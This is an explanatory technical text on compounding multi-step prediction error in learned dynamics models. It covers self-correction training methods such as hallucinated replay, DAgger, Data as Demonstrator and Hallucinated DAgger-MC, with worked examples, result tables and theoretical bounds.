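The quadrotor study by Rao and colleagues falls between these extremes. They simulated 20,000 ten-second flights, varying the drone's mass, drag and motors, and sampled them 20 times a second. The study uses two models, one of which predicts the physical state directly. The other is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which turns recent states into a latent state and learns to predict future latent states. A second network converts the predicted latent states back into positions, speeds and angles.

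| | Direct model | Latent model |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding ratio, step 60 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Error rate, about step 30 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Error rate, step 60 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The latent model's error grows about half as fast, but the error rate is still rising for both models at step 60, so neither curve is levelling off. This is expected for a drone because nothing holds its position fixed, and a constant error in acceleration makes the position error grow with the square of time.

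Rao and colleagues credit the latent state for the difference. The comparison can't quite establish this, because they trained the latent model on 20-step rollouts but describe direct prediction as trained on single steps. The absolute errors also suggest another cause, built-in physics. Average position error was 8.80 metres for the direct model and 5.56 for the latent model when an ordinary network did the translation. It fell to 1.43 when the translation used the known equations of motion and the network supplied only corrections. Built-in physics reduced the error by a factor of 3.9, and the switch to a latent state, with its different training, by a factor of 1.6.

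### A steep curve can belong to the better model

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of model on simple simulated physics, such as a rolling cylinder or a spinning top, and on some games. All four trained on the same randomly collected episodes. Each then received 10 real steps and predicted the next 90 from the actions alone.

One of the four models, MoSim, learns the rate at which the state changes and integrates it over time. Its error was low at first and then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three models (a recurrent network, a transformer and a diffusion model) changed much less with the horizon. Li and colleagues attribute the growth in MoSim's error to weak self-correction, because MoSim predicts each state only from the one before.

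That makes MoSim sound like the worst of the four. Over the full 90 steps, however, it was by far the most accurate on several physics tasks:

| Mean squared error over 90 steps | MoSim | Diffusion | Transformer | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rotation | 0.00000013 | 0.0012 | 0.023 | 0.084 |
| Ball on a string | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Spinning top | 0.63 | 2.3 | 64 | 342 |
| Pong (video game) | 2,684 | 333 | 546 | 1,095 |

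Part of the difference in growth probably comes from different starting errors. If errors can't exceed 1, an error that starts at one in a million can grow a millionfold, while one that starts at 0.1 can grow only tenfold. A curve may therefore be flat because its error started near the maximum.

On the spinning top, the error fell later in the rollout. Li and colleagues think this is because the top eventually comes to rest. This is the same effect as in Lambert's stable systems, where the influence of the starting state fades.

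### Flat because the model predicts an average

Li and colleagues suggest that the three flatter curves may also stay flat because the models gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely instead on the general dynamics they have learned. They don't test this explanation, but it is a serious possibility for any flat curve.

In Wang and colleagues' process, each value is 0.9 times the last plus noise, and the values have a long-run variance of about 5.26. The rollout of any stable linear model of such a process shrinks towards the average, which is zero here, so its long-run squared error equals the variance of the process, however good or bad the model is. For example, a model that multiplies by 0.9 at each step has a one-step error of 1, while a bad model that multiplies by 0.5 has a one-step error of 1.84. By step 16 their errors are 5.08 and 5.26, which are nearly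 the same, and both level off at 5.26.

Squared error actually favours the dull forecast. Across many test trajectories at a given step, let the true values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let the predictions have $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Then

$$\text{MSE} = (\hat\mu - \mu)^2 + (\hat\sigma - \sigma)^2 + 2\sigma\hat\sigma(1 - r).$$

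The terms measure error in the average, error in the amount of variation, and loss of correlation. When a rollout no longer correlates with the real trajectory ($r = 0$), a model that still produces realistic motion, with the right average and variation, has an error of $2\sigma^2$. A model that predicts only the average has an error of $\sigma^2$, so ranking by long-horizon error favors it over the realistic model.

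The graph experiments show how little a flat curve can reveal. These are median squared errors across the seven layouts:

| Model | 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network | 0.0018 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 | 0.00022 |
| Network that ignores the graph | 0.13 | 0.0011 | 0.00026 | 0.00030 |
| GCN | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The one-step error of the network that ignores the graph is about 70 times that of the message-passing network, which passes information along the connections between nodes. By 32 steps the ratio falls to 1.4, probably because the simulated nodes settle near fixed values and then only jitter. The simulator's noise has a variance of 0.0001, not far below these errors, so any model that has learned the fixed values will have low error at long horizons.

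Song and Cai also report that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the GCN collapse, leaving a model they describe as close to a constant predictor. The number of diverging runs fell from 10 to 4 out of 21, which alone would suggest an improvement, but the median 32-step error rose slightly, from 0.995 to 1.091.

When rollouts collapse, those from different starting states also drift together, and the predictions vary less than the real states do. Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *LeHami*, measured this with four ratios that compare rollouts with real trajectories. They tested models that learn from images on five simulated systems, including pendulums, a mass on a spring and a cart with a pole. Both a plain feedforward predictor and a transformer contracted the rollouts on all five systems. The true dynamics of the pendulums preserve the volume that a cloud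 of nearby states fills, so the loss of volume there comes from the model.

Such a contraction is barely visible during training. If a model shrinks differences by 1% per step, 92% of a difference remains after the 8 steps these models trained on, but only about 60% after 50. Yalovetzky and colleagues built a predictor that preserves volume whatever its weights, so distinct states can't merge. Of the three predictors, all using the same encoder, it was the most accurate at long horizons on four of the five systems for position and on three for velocity. The ordinary predictors were better at short horizons on two systems.

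LeWorldModel, an existing model with an ordinary predictor but a richer encoder that takes three frames at once, beat the volume-preserving model on four of the five systems. Contraction was therefore still not the main limit on these models' performance.

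## How can a model be trained to correct its own mistakes?

Much of the avoidable error in a rollout comes from how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. An obvious remedy is to train the model on such inputs, which are plentiful in its own rollouts. It is harder to find the correct next state for each one. For example, a rollout may place a pendulum at a point off the circle it swings along, and nobody can record what happens next from there because a real pendulum never reaches that point.

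Two early methods, hallucinated replay and Data as Demonstrator, take the answer from the recording. They run the model alongside a recorded trajectory, using the same actions, so that at time $t$ the model has reached $\hat{s}_t$ while the real system was at $s_t$. Ordinary training uses the pair on the left, and these methods add the pair on the right:

$$(s_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1} \qquad\qquad (\hat{s}_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1}.$$

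Suppose a pendulum model predicts the impossible position (0.6, 0.82) when the true position is (0.6, 0.8). It then trains on a pair with the impossible position as input and the true position one step later as the target. The three pendulum models described earlier fit the real data equally well, but the one that resets the radius to 1 fits these new pairs best. *Self-correction* is the ability to predict the right next state from an input that contains the model's own error.

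### Hallucinated replay

Talvitie introduced hallucinated replay in 2014 and tested it on a small game called Mini-Golf. The screen is a black-and-white image, 20 pixels wide and 3 high, showing a ball, a wall, and a pit with a cover that moves from side to side. The agent's only real decision is when to hit the ball. The ball then rolls right, knocks the wall down, bounces back to the left edge and rolls right again. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the cover is in the right place for the ball to cross the pit, and nothing if the ball falls in. Because the reward comes long after the hit, a planner needs long rollouts to time the hit correctly.

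The model predicts each pixel separately, from a patch of surrounding pixels in the last two images and from the last two actions. A patch 9 pixels wide and 3 high contains everything needed for perfect predictions. Talvitie shrank it to 7×3, which makes the model class *misspecified*, meaning that no model in it matches the real game. For a pixel right next to the ball, the smaller patch doesn't show whether the ball is touching the wall and so about to bounce back. The model can at best give that pixel some chance of turning black.

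In a rollout, one of these pixels eventually turns black when it shouldn't. The real game never produces such an image, so the models for the neighbouring pixels weren't trained on any like it, and they add more stray pixels. The picture soon turns to noise and no longer shows whether the ball would have crossed the pit.

Hallucinated replay picks a random past moment $t$ and keeps the real image at $t$ as the target. It then replaces part of the input with images sampled from the model. Talvitie tried three ways of doing this:

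- *Shallow sample* replaces only the most recent input image, with one that the model predicts from real images.
- *Deep sample* replaces either of the two input images, chosen at random. A flawed image stays in the input for two steps of a rollout, so the model has to cope with it in both positions.
- *Deep context* starts a rollout $l$ steps before $t$ and uses its images as input, so they can contain errors that have already compounded. The length $l$ has probability $1/2^l$, which makes half of these rollouts a single step long.

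The name is a play on *experience replay*, the common practice of retraining on randomly chosen past transitions. Talvitie compared the method with ordinary experience replay and with no replay, using the same planner throughout. For each available action, the planner ran 50 rollouts of up to 80 steps, with random actions after the first, and chose the action with the highest average reward.

With the 7×3 patch, planning with models trained only on real images did no better than acting at random, with or without experience replay. All three forms of hallucinated replay led to nearly perfect planning. Yet their one-step predictions were no more accurate than those of the models trained only on real images, and deep context's were much worse, as measured by log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome). A model trained with hallucinated replay still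 makes the initial mistake of turning a stray pixel black, but it has also learned that a lone black pixel turns white at the next step, so it corrects the mistake.

The game, planner and model class were the same and only the training inputs differed, so this is unusually clean evidence that one-step accuracy can be a poor predictor of a model's usefulness.

Deep sample did better than deep context, although deep context's inputs look more like those in a real rollout. Talvitie suggests that images from longer rollouts may have been too garbled to learn from, especially early in training.

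### When the flaw seems harmless

Two variants of Mini-Golf show how little it takes to spoil a rollout. Both use the full 9×3 patch, so the model can predict the ball, the wall and the pit perfectly.

In one variant, Talvitie added a column of blinking lights that has no effect on the game. The lights follow a pattern that depends on the last three images, but the model receives only two. In the real game exactly one light is on at a time, but in rollouts lights came on and off at random. These unfamiliar combinations disturbed the pixels next to them and then the rest of the picture, which made the model trained in the usual way useless for planning. The model trained with hallucinated replay couldn't predict the lights either, but the ball stayed intact in its rollouts.

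The other variant displays the score as a digit at the end of each episode. An ordinarily trained model learns to predict the reward from this digit, which is perfectly reliable in real images. But the patch is too small to model the digit properly, so in rollouts the digit is useless for predicting the reward. Hallucinated replay taught the model to predict the reward from other information, such as the position of the ball, although it didn't improve the digit either.

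### When a perfect model is available

In the original game with the 9×3 patch, where ordinary training works well, hallucinated replay slowed learning. One-step accuracy stayed lower than with ordinary training, and planning performance lagged before catching up. Talvitie could remove the delay by using ordinary replay for the first 50 episodes, because the early samples are mostly meaningless.

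Hallucinated replay did not help during training when a perfect model could be learned, even though a half-trained model also makes errors in its rollouts. This was true even in a version with six walls, where planning requires much longer rollouts. A half-trained model's errors are scattered over the whole image, and Talvitie suggests that learning to correct them may take more data than learning to predict accurately.

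The models in these experiments were a kind of decision tree. When Talvitie used small neural networks instead, the main result with the 7×3 patch was the same. With the 9×3 patch there was little slowdown, but starting hallucinated replay late now hurt performance, because the network had to adjust to a sudden change in its inputs.

The benefit of hallucinated replay depended on the number of hidden units (the network's internal values). With full patches but only 5 hidden units, ordinary training improved play quickly but levelled off below the best possible. Hallucinated replay was slower but ended up with better play. With 2 hidden units neither method worked, and with enough units hallucinated replay was unnecessary. It seems to help when a model can learn some of the dynamics but not all of them, which is probably true of most models of complicated environments.

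Hallucinated replay needs a deterministic environment, because in a random one the rollout and the recording can differ by chance even when the model has made no mistake.

### DAgger and no-regret learning

Hallucinated replay came without a theoretical guarantee. Data as Demonstrator, or DaD, has one, which it takes from an imitation-learning algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). Ross and colleagues developed DAgger to avoid the $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes that behavioral cloning can make. In its simplest form it works as follows:

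1. Train a policy on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Run the policy, mistakes included, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, saying what the learner should have done. The new data therefore cover situations the expert never gets into. Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert drove, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The DAgger policy, which got one lap of new data (about 1,000 examples) per round, stopped falling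 off after 15 rounds.

Another experiment with DAgger is closer to multi-step prediction. A program reads a handwritten word one letter at a time, and its prediction for each letter becomes part of the input for the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as input (teacher forcing) raised this to 83.6%, and training with the program's own predictions as input (DAgger) raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, perhaps because the previous letter is only a small part of the input and the image of the current letter always comes from the data.

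The guarantee for DAgger relies on *no-regret learning*. In round $i$, the algorithm commits to a policy $\pi_i$ and then receives data from the states that $\pi_i$ visits. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of any policy $\pi$ on those data. The average *regret* after $N$ rounds is

$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \underbrace{\min_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)}_{\epsilon_N}.$$

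The first term is the loss of the policies that the algorithm used, each on its own data. The second, $\epsilon_N$, is the loss of the single policy that would have been best over all the rounds. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

Retraining on all the data so far is called Follow-the-Leader, because each round uses the policy with the lowest total loss on that data. It is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has this property, but training a neural network generally doesn't. Other no-regret algorithms also work, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of gradient descent on each new batch of data.

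The guarantee takes one more line. The smallest of $N$ numbers can't exceed their average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;=\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

As $\gamma_N$ approaches zero, at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of about $\epsilon_N$ or less on the states *it* visits, whereas behavioral cloning only controls the loss on states the expert visits. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, the policy's extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. When the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

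### Data as Demonstrator

To apply DAgger to dynamics models, Venkatraman and colleagues needed an expert who could say what comes after a state that may be impossible. They used the training data as this "demonstrator". DaD starts from a set of recorded trajectories and any method for fitting a one-step model. The original version has no actions:

1. Put every real pair $(s_t, s_{t+1})$ into a dataset $D$.
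2. Train a first model on $D$.
3. For each recorded trajectory, start the newest model at the first state and roll it out for the length of the recording.
4. Pair each predicted state $\hat{s}_t$ with the recorded state $s_{t+1}$.
5. Add these pairs to $D$, without removing any earlier ones.
6. Train a new model on $D$, exactly as in ordinary one-step training.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a chosen number of rounds, then return the model with the lowest error on separate validation trajectories.

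DaD rolls out the model only to make new data, so the fitting method needs no changes and doesn't have to compute gradients through a rollout. DaD therefore works with methods that don't use gradients, such as decision trees.

Venkatraman also suggests starting rollouts from other points in a recording, which makes better use of the data. He adds that it may help to discard predictions that have strayed far from the recording, since a good model should never stray that far. Talvitie later observed that the early methods of this kind all limited the depth of their training rollouts, presumably to avoid very noisy samples.

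### A worked example

Suppose the true system multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step, and the recorded states are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The model has the form $x \to ax$, and an early version has $a = 0.95$. (Least squares on the real pairs would give exactly 0.9, so the example has to start from a model that is wrong for some other reason, such as stopping training too soon.)

Starting from 1, the model predicts 0.95 and then 0.9025. DaD pairs these predictions with the recorded states that come one step later, which gives (0.95, 0.81) and (0.9025, 0.729). Both pairs call for a multiplier below 0.9, namely 0.853 and 0.808, because the model must bring the state down as the true system does and also remove its own earlier error. For a model of this form, least squares gives

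$$a = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{2.219 + 1.427}{2.466 + 1.717} = 0.872,$$

where the first number in each sum comes from the three real pairs and the second from the two new ones.

The new model is too low, so its rollout passes through 0.872 and 0.760, below the true states. The next pairs, (0.872, 0.81) and (0.760, 0.729), call for multipliers of 0.929 and 0.959. Refitting to all seven pairs gives 0.889:

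| | $a$ | Predicted state after three steps (true value 0.729) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.950 | 0.857 |
| Round 1 | 0.872 | 0.663 |
| Round 2 | 0.889 | 0.702 |
| Round 3 | 0.894 | 0.716 |

The added pairs first push $a$ past the true value of 0.9, and then it moves back towards 0.9 as pairs from better models outweigh the early ones. This correction depends on keeping the old data. If each round used only the newest pairs, $a$ would go from 0.95 to 0.831, then 1.007, then 0.761, getting farther from 0.9 each time.

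The example also shows a drawback of the method. The true system would go from 0.95 to 0.855, not 0.81, so the new pair misdescribes the dynamics. A state off the pendulum's circle has no true next state, so a correction there can't contradict the dynamics. But here every prediction is a possible state, and a perfect model was available from the start. DaD can only interfere with learning that model, much as hallucinated replay slowed learning in Mini-Golf with the 9×3 patch.

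### What the guarantee covers

Let $\ell_i(f)$ now be the loss of a model $f$ on the pairs made from rollouts of model $f_i$. For $f_i$ itself, the prediction from $\hat{s}_t$ is the rollout's next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, and the target is $s_{t+1}$, so the loss measures the multi-step error directly. The argument for DAgger then applies unchanged. Some model in the sequence has a multi-step error of at most $\epsilon_N$ plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. For linear or kernel regression with a penalised squared loss, Venkatraman shows that a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ is enough to bound the total error over $T$ steps by a multiple of $T\epsilon_N$.

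This bound is not directly comparable to the exponential bound for one-step training, though it looks much better. The exponential bound starts from the one-step error on real states, which can be tiny, whereas $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best model on a mixture of inputs from many flawed rollouts. That error can be large however the model is trained. In the worked example, the real data map 0.9 to 0.81 while an added pair maps 0.9025 to 0.729, and no smooth model of reasonable steepness fits both. The problem is worse in a chaotic system, where after enough steps the predicted state contains no information about the real one, so no model could recover the true next state from it.

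According to Venkatraman, the theorem means that either the added pairs conflict with one another and DaD fails to find a good model, or DaD finds one that performs well after enough rounds. The theorem can't be used to predict which will happen.

The proof also requires an unlimited number of new recorded trajectories in every round. For a limited number $m$ per round, Ross and colleagues prove a version for DAgger with an extra error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{mN}$, but this version also requires new trajectories each round. Venkatraman reused a single batch in every round to save data, as is common with such methods. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the model learns corrections that work only for those recordings. Tests on held-out trajectories are needed to determine whether DaD helps in practice.

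The guarantee applies to some model in the sequence, not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends by using validation data to choose a model. In Venkatraman's experiments, the multi-step error did not always fall from one round to the next.

### Results on held-out trajectories

Venkatraman tested DaD on short videos and on simulations of a pendulum, a cartpole (a pole hinged to a moving cart) and a helicopter, holding out 10% of the trajectories. The pendulum and cartpole ran without control, with 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps each. The helicopter, which has a 21-dimensional state, ran under a controller designed to make it hover. The model didn't receive the controller's actions, so it had to infer their effect from the state.

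One of the two fitting methods was linear regression on *random Fourier features*, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the state variables. With enough of them, a linear fit can approximate a smooth nonlinear function. The other was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the error over the whole rollout as a percentage of the trajectory's own size, so a forecast of all zeros would score 100:

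| System | Fitting method | One-step training | With DaD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Fourier features | 6.0 | 3.3 | 44.7% |
| Cartpole | Fourier features | 19.7 | 8.5 | 57.1% |
| Helicopter | Fourier features | 44.2 | 25.3 | 42.8% |
| Cartpole | Random forest | 18.2 | 11.9 | 34.7% |
| Helicopter | Random forest | 33.9 | 33.8 | 0.33% |
| Video of a flag | Fourier features | 80.7 | 67.2 | 16.7% |
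| Video of a flag | Random forest | 86.3 | 29.4 | 66.0% |
| Video of a fireplace | Fourier features | 92.8 | 81.4 | 12.3% |

DaD needs no new data, yet with Fourier features it roughly halved the error on all three physical systems. It gave almost no improvement with the random forest on the helicopter. Venkatraman warns that random forests can overfit over successive rounds, and limited the size of the trees to prevent this, but it isn't clear that overfitting explains the result. The forest also started with a lower error than the Fourier features. Its predictions are averages of states seen in training, so its rollouts can't go far outside the data, and there may have been less for DaD to correct.

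On the fireplace video, rollouts from one-step training faded to the average image about halfway through. DaD kept the flames sharper and more believable, but its error of 81 means the predicted flames mostly didn't match the real ones.

The one-step loss generally rose at first and then levelled off, because each round of DaD added harder examples to the dataset. Someone tracking only this loss would have concluded that DaD was making the model worse.

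### A slot car that stays on the track

The clearest picture of what DaD changes inside a model comes from a linear one. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, modelled a toy slot car from overhead camera measurements of its position on the track. They used *subspace identification*, a standard way to fit a linear model with a hidden state $x_t$ and input $u_t$:

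$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t .$$

DaD then refitted only the matrix $A$, because the inputs are the same in a rollout as in the recording.

In one recording, the largest eigenvalue of the original $A$ was 1.0122, just above the stability limit of 1, so an error in the corresponding direction grows by a factor of 38 over 300 steps. After DaD the largest eigenvalue was 0.9986, and the same error shrinks by about a third. At 50 steps, DaD barely changed the position error, which went from 0.0125 to 0.0120 with the track length scaled to 1. At 300 steps, the error fell from 0.54, which is too large to be useful, to 0.029.

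On a second slot-car recording, where the original model was already reasonable, DaD reduced the error at 300 steps only from 0.0087 to 0.0079 and slightly increased it at some shorter horizons. The large gain in the first recording came from repairing an unstable model. DaD found a stable model without directly limiting the eigenvalues, because an unstable model fits the added pairs badly. The stable model's largest eigenvalues generally ended up close to 1, so its predictions kept the car's motion instead of shrinking to the average.

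### Controlled systems and real robots

Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, extended DaD to systems with actions. DaD then rolls out the model using the recorded actions and adds training pairs of the form $(\hat{s}_t, a_t) \to s_{t+1}$. It doesn't use the actions the policy would choose in the predicted states, because the policy will only encounter real states on the real system.

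DaD ran inside the method of Ross and Bagnell, an outer loop that alternates between running the current policy on the real system and refitting the model. Each round of the outer loop also adds data from a separate exploration policy. DaD then adds corrections for the model's own errors without any further trials on the robot. The training rollouts were shorter than the control task because DaD can make one-step predictions a little worse, and a single bad action early on can be disastrous for a helicopter.

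All the experiments compared the outer loop alone with the two loops together. Venkatraman describes the results in the thesis that includes this work:

- In simulation, a helicopter had to hover after starting up to 10 metres from its target. DaD lowered the cost dramatically. When the exploration data came from random actions, the outer loop alone often failed to find a stable policy, while adding DaD led to stable flight. Without any exploration data, DaD made no significant difference.
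- A simulated cartpole had to swing its pole upright. DaD helped, but less when the researchers added noise to the motor commands.
- A small wheeled robot, the Videre Erratic, had to drive to a given position. It carried out a whole sequence of actions planned in advance, without correcting its course along the way, and DaD gave a significant improvement.
- A Baxter robot arm had to move its seven joints to a target position. The improvement was small.

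Venkatraman attributes the weak result on the arm to noise in its chain of motors and to the task being fairly easy. With noisy motors, the same commands lead to different trajectories, so some error remains that no correction can remove. The wheeled robot is closer to the ideal case for DaD because its plan depended entirely on a long rollout. But each comparison used only five trials, or three for the wheeled robot, so the results on physical robots are encouraging but not conclusive.

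## When does training on a model's own predictions help, and when does it harm?

Hallucinated replay and Data as Demonstrator pair a state from the model's rollout with the next state in the recording. This makes sense if the two trajectories differ because the model made a mistake, but they can also differ by chance. In Talvitie's example, the environment flips a fair coin once, and the coin then stays as it landed. A perfect model gives heads and tails equal probability for the flip and predicts no change afterwards. A quarter of the time, the coin lands heads in the environment while the model samples tails. The next training pair has tails as its input and heads as its target, which penalises the model for correctly predicting that tails stays tails.

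The two flips are independent, so half of the rollouts that show tails are paired with a real coin that shows heads. A model trained only on pairs of predicted and real states would learn that the coin is flipped again at every step. More data wouldn't help, because the new pairs would contradict each other in the same way.

Measurement noise that is independent from one step to the next is a harmless kind of randomness because, as Talvitie noted in 2014, it doesn't affect what happens afterwards. Even if the model's sampled noise differs from the recording's, the correct next state is the same.

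A random policy can cause the coin problem even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the agent has two actions, which set the coin to heads or tails. It picks a side at random on the first step and then keeps choosing the side the coin shows. If the agent samples its actions separately in the environment and the model, it may pick heads in one and tails in the other, and the perfect model is again trained on contradictory pairs.

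Using the same actions in both trajectories removes the contradiction. But a policy that responds to the state would choose different actions in the model's state, so the model may never train on some of the situations that the policy reaches in a rollout. A *blind policy*, which chooses each action from its earlier actions alone, avoids this problem because the same action sequence is a fair sample of its behaviour in both trajectories.

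### Why self-correction matters more than one-step error

Let $s$ be the real state at some step and $z$ the model's state at the same step, after the same actions. In a deterministic environment, action $a$ takes $s$ to a single successor, $\sigma(s,a)$. The ordinary one-step error is the probability that the model misses this successor when it starts from $s$, $1-\hat{P}(\sigma(s,a)\mid s,a)$. The *hallucinated one-step error* is the probability that it misses the same successor when it starts from $z$, $1-\hat{P}(\sigma(s,a)\mid z,a)$. It measures how badly the model fails to correct its own errors.

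Talvitie proved a chain of bounds for deterministic environments and blind policies. Let $\epsilon_{val}$ be the average error in the value that the model assigns to the policy over $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $M$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_{val} &\le M\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_t-\hat{D}_t\rVert_1\\
&\le 2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,z,a)\sim H_t}\big[1-\hat{P}(\sigma(s,a)\mid z,a)\big]\\
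&\le \frac{2M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_t}\big[1-\hat{P}(\sigma(s,a)\mid s,a)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

$D_t$ and $\hat{D}_t$ are the distributions of states and actions at step $t$ in the environment and in the model, respectively. $H_t$ is the joint distribution of the real state, the model's state and the action when the same action sequence runs in both. The first line bounds the value error by the multi-step error, the second by the hallucinated error, and the third by the ordinary one-step error.

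The last line is the earlier one-step bound for the deterministic case, which allows for no recovery. The proof gets from the second line to the third by separating the cases where the model is in the right state from those where it isn't. In the right state, the hallucinated and ordinary errors are the same. In a wrong state, the proof assumes that the model will certainly miss the next state too, which gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

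Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and rollouts last 15 steps, so no value can exceed 7.9. Two models each miss the right successor of a real state 1% of the time, but only one of them recovers from its mistakes:

| | Bound from one-step error | Bound from hallucinated error |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers on the next step | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Never recovers | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The one-step bound is the same for both models, but the hallucinated bound is almost six times smaller for the model that recovers. Both are upper bounds, so a model with lower hallucinated error can still do worse on a particular task.

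The theorem assumes a blind policy, meaning one that chooses actions without regard to the state, and deterministic dynamics. Planners commonly continue rollouts by choosing actions uniformly at random, which satisfies the first assumption. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally responds to the state, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Talvitie points out that Atari video games satisfy the second assumption, although people often perceive them as random. Talvitie also notes that researchers often add randomness to simulated tasks to stand in for complicated deterministic effects, such as a robot's wheels slipping on debris.

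This defence works for the theorem but only partly for the training method. If the coin's landing depends on details that the model can't see, the environment is deterministic and the bounds hold. But the model's prediction is still unrelated to the real outcome, so the training pairs contradict each other as before. A model that flips the coin again at every step has the same hallucinated error as one that leaves it alone. For a blind policy, the two models are equally good, because the policy's value depends only on how likely each state is at each step. However, a policy that looks at the coin and bets on what it will show next would win every time in the real environment and only half the time in the model that keeps flipping.

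### Hallucinated DAgger-MC

Talvitie turned the theorem into an algorithm by combining hallucinated training with Ross and Bagnell's outer loop of acting and refitting. The planner is the one from Mini-Golf, except that it can continue its rollouts with any blind policy. The algorithm uses a separate model for each rollout step. Model 1 predicts the first step from a real state, model 2 predicts the second from model 1's output, and so on.

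1. Collect some initial data, fit all the models, and build the first planner from them.
2. Choose a real state and action to start from. Half of these come from running the current planner in the environment, and a quarter from an *exploration distribution*, which should cover the states that a good policy would visit. For the rest, the planner picks the action, usually in a state one step on from the exploration distribution.
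3. From there, run the same randomly chosen actions in the environment and in the models.
4. At each step $t$, add a training pair for model $t$, with the model's state and the action as input and the environment's next state as target.
5. After a set number of rollouts, update every model, rebuild the planner, and return to step 2.

An earlier version, DAgger-MC, is the same except that step 4 uses the real state as the input. Both need an environment that can restart from chosen states, usually a simulator.

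The guarantee for Hallucinated DAgger-MC has the same form as DAgger's. If the learning method is no-regret, the planners' average performance approaches that of any comparison policy, apart from a gap that depends on the hallucinated error of the best available models, the planner's own weaknesses, and how well the exploration distribution covers the comparison policy's states. However, the algorithm may not find the best combination of models, because each model is trained to minimise its own error, even when a slightly worse prediction at one step would give the later models easier inputs.

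Talvitie tested the algorithm on Shooter, the spaceship game in which moving bullseyes caused a model with the lowest possible one-step error to fail. Each shot subtracts 1 point, hitting a target adds 10, and hitting it in the bullseye's column adds 10 more. The model predicts each pixel from the 7×7 patch around it in the last image, which is enough to predict everything except the bullseyes' movement. The planner used 50 random rollouts of 15 steps for each action. Every round of training added 500 rollouts, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

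With moving bullseyes, Hallucinated DAgger-MC learned a good policy. DAgger-MC failed whether it used one model or a separate one for each step, so using separate models doesn't by itself explain Hallucinated DAgger-MC's success. With fixed bullseyes, which the model can represent perfectly, DAgger-MC did better than Hallucinated DAgger-MC, whose later models still had to learn from noisy inputs. Those models should eventually become perfect, but that may take a very long time. Mini-Golf had shown the same pattern.

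The moving bullseyes are also a mild form of hidden randomness. The model can't predict which way a bullseye in the middle will go, but a bullseye at either edge has to turn back, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the picture for long. A game with a lasting random outcome, like the coin's, would be a harder test.

### Why deep training rollouts can ruin a good model

Using a separate model for each step is inconvenient, so Talvitie also tried a single model for all steps, on the version with fixed bullseyes. He raised the limit on the length of the training rollouts gradually, because rollouts from early in training are too garbled to learn from. The model did well while the training rollouts were short, but got worse as they grew towards 15 steps, even though a perfect model was available.

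The cause is a feedback loop: training the model to correct a large error also changes the rollouts that its next training inputs come from. Suppose that after several steps the targets have vanished from the model's image but are still there in the real game. The training pair then trains the model to predict that targets can appear out of nowhere. Because a single model makes the predictions at every step, its next rollouts contain targets that appear in the wrong places, and those images produce even stranger training pairs.

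When each step of the rollout has its own model, no model can affect its own inputs. Model 1 always starts from real states, so it can converge first. Model 2's inputs then stop changing, so it can converge too, and so on through the rollout. But longer rollouts need more models, and none of them is trained to predict beyond the final step.

The practical substitute is to keep training rollouts short. In the single-model experiment, shorter training rollouts produced better policies. In later work on Shooter, Talvitie used only the first two training pairs from each rollout. The first pair starts from a real state, so the model trained on its own predictions only one step deep. Neither theory nor experiment gives a principled way to choose this depth for a new problem.

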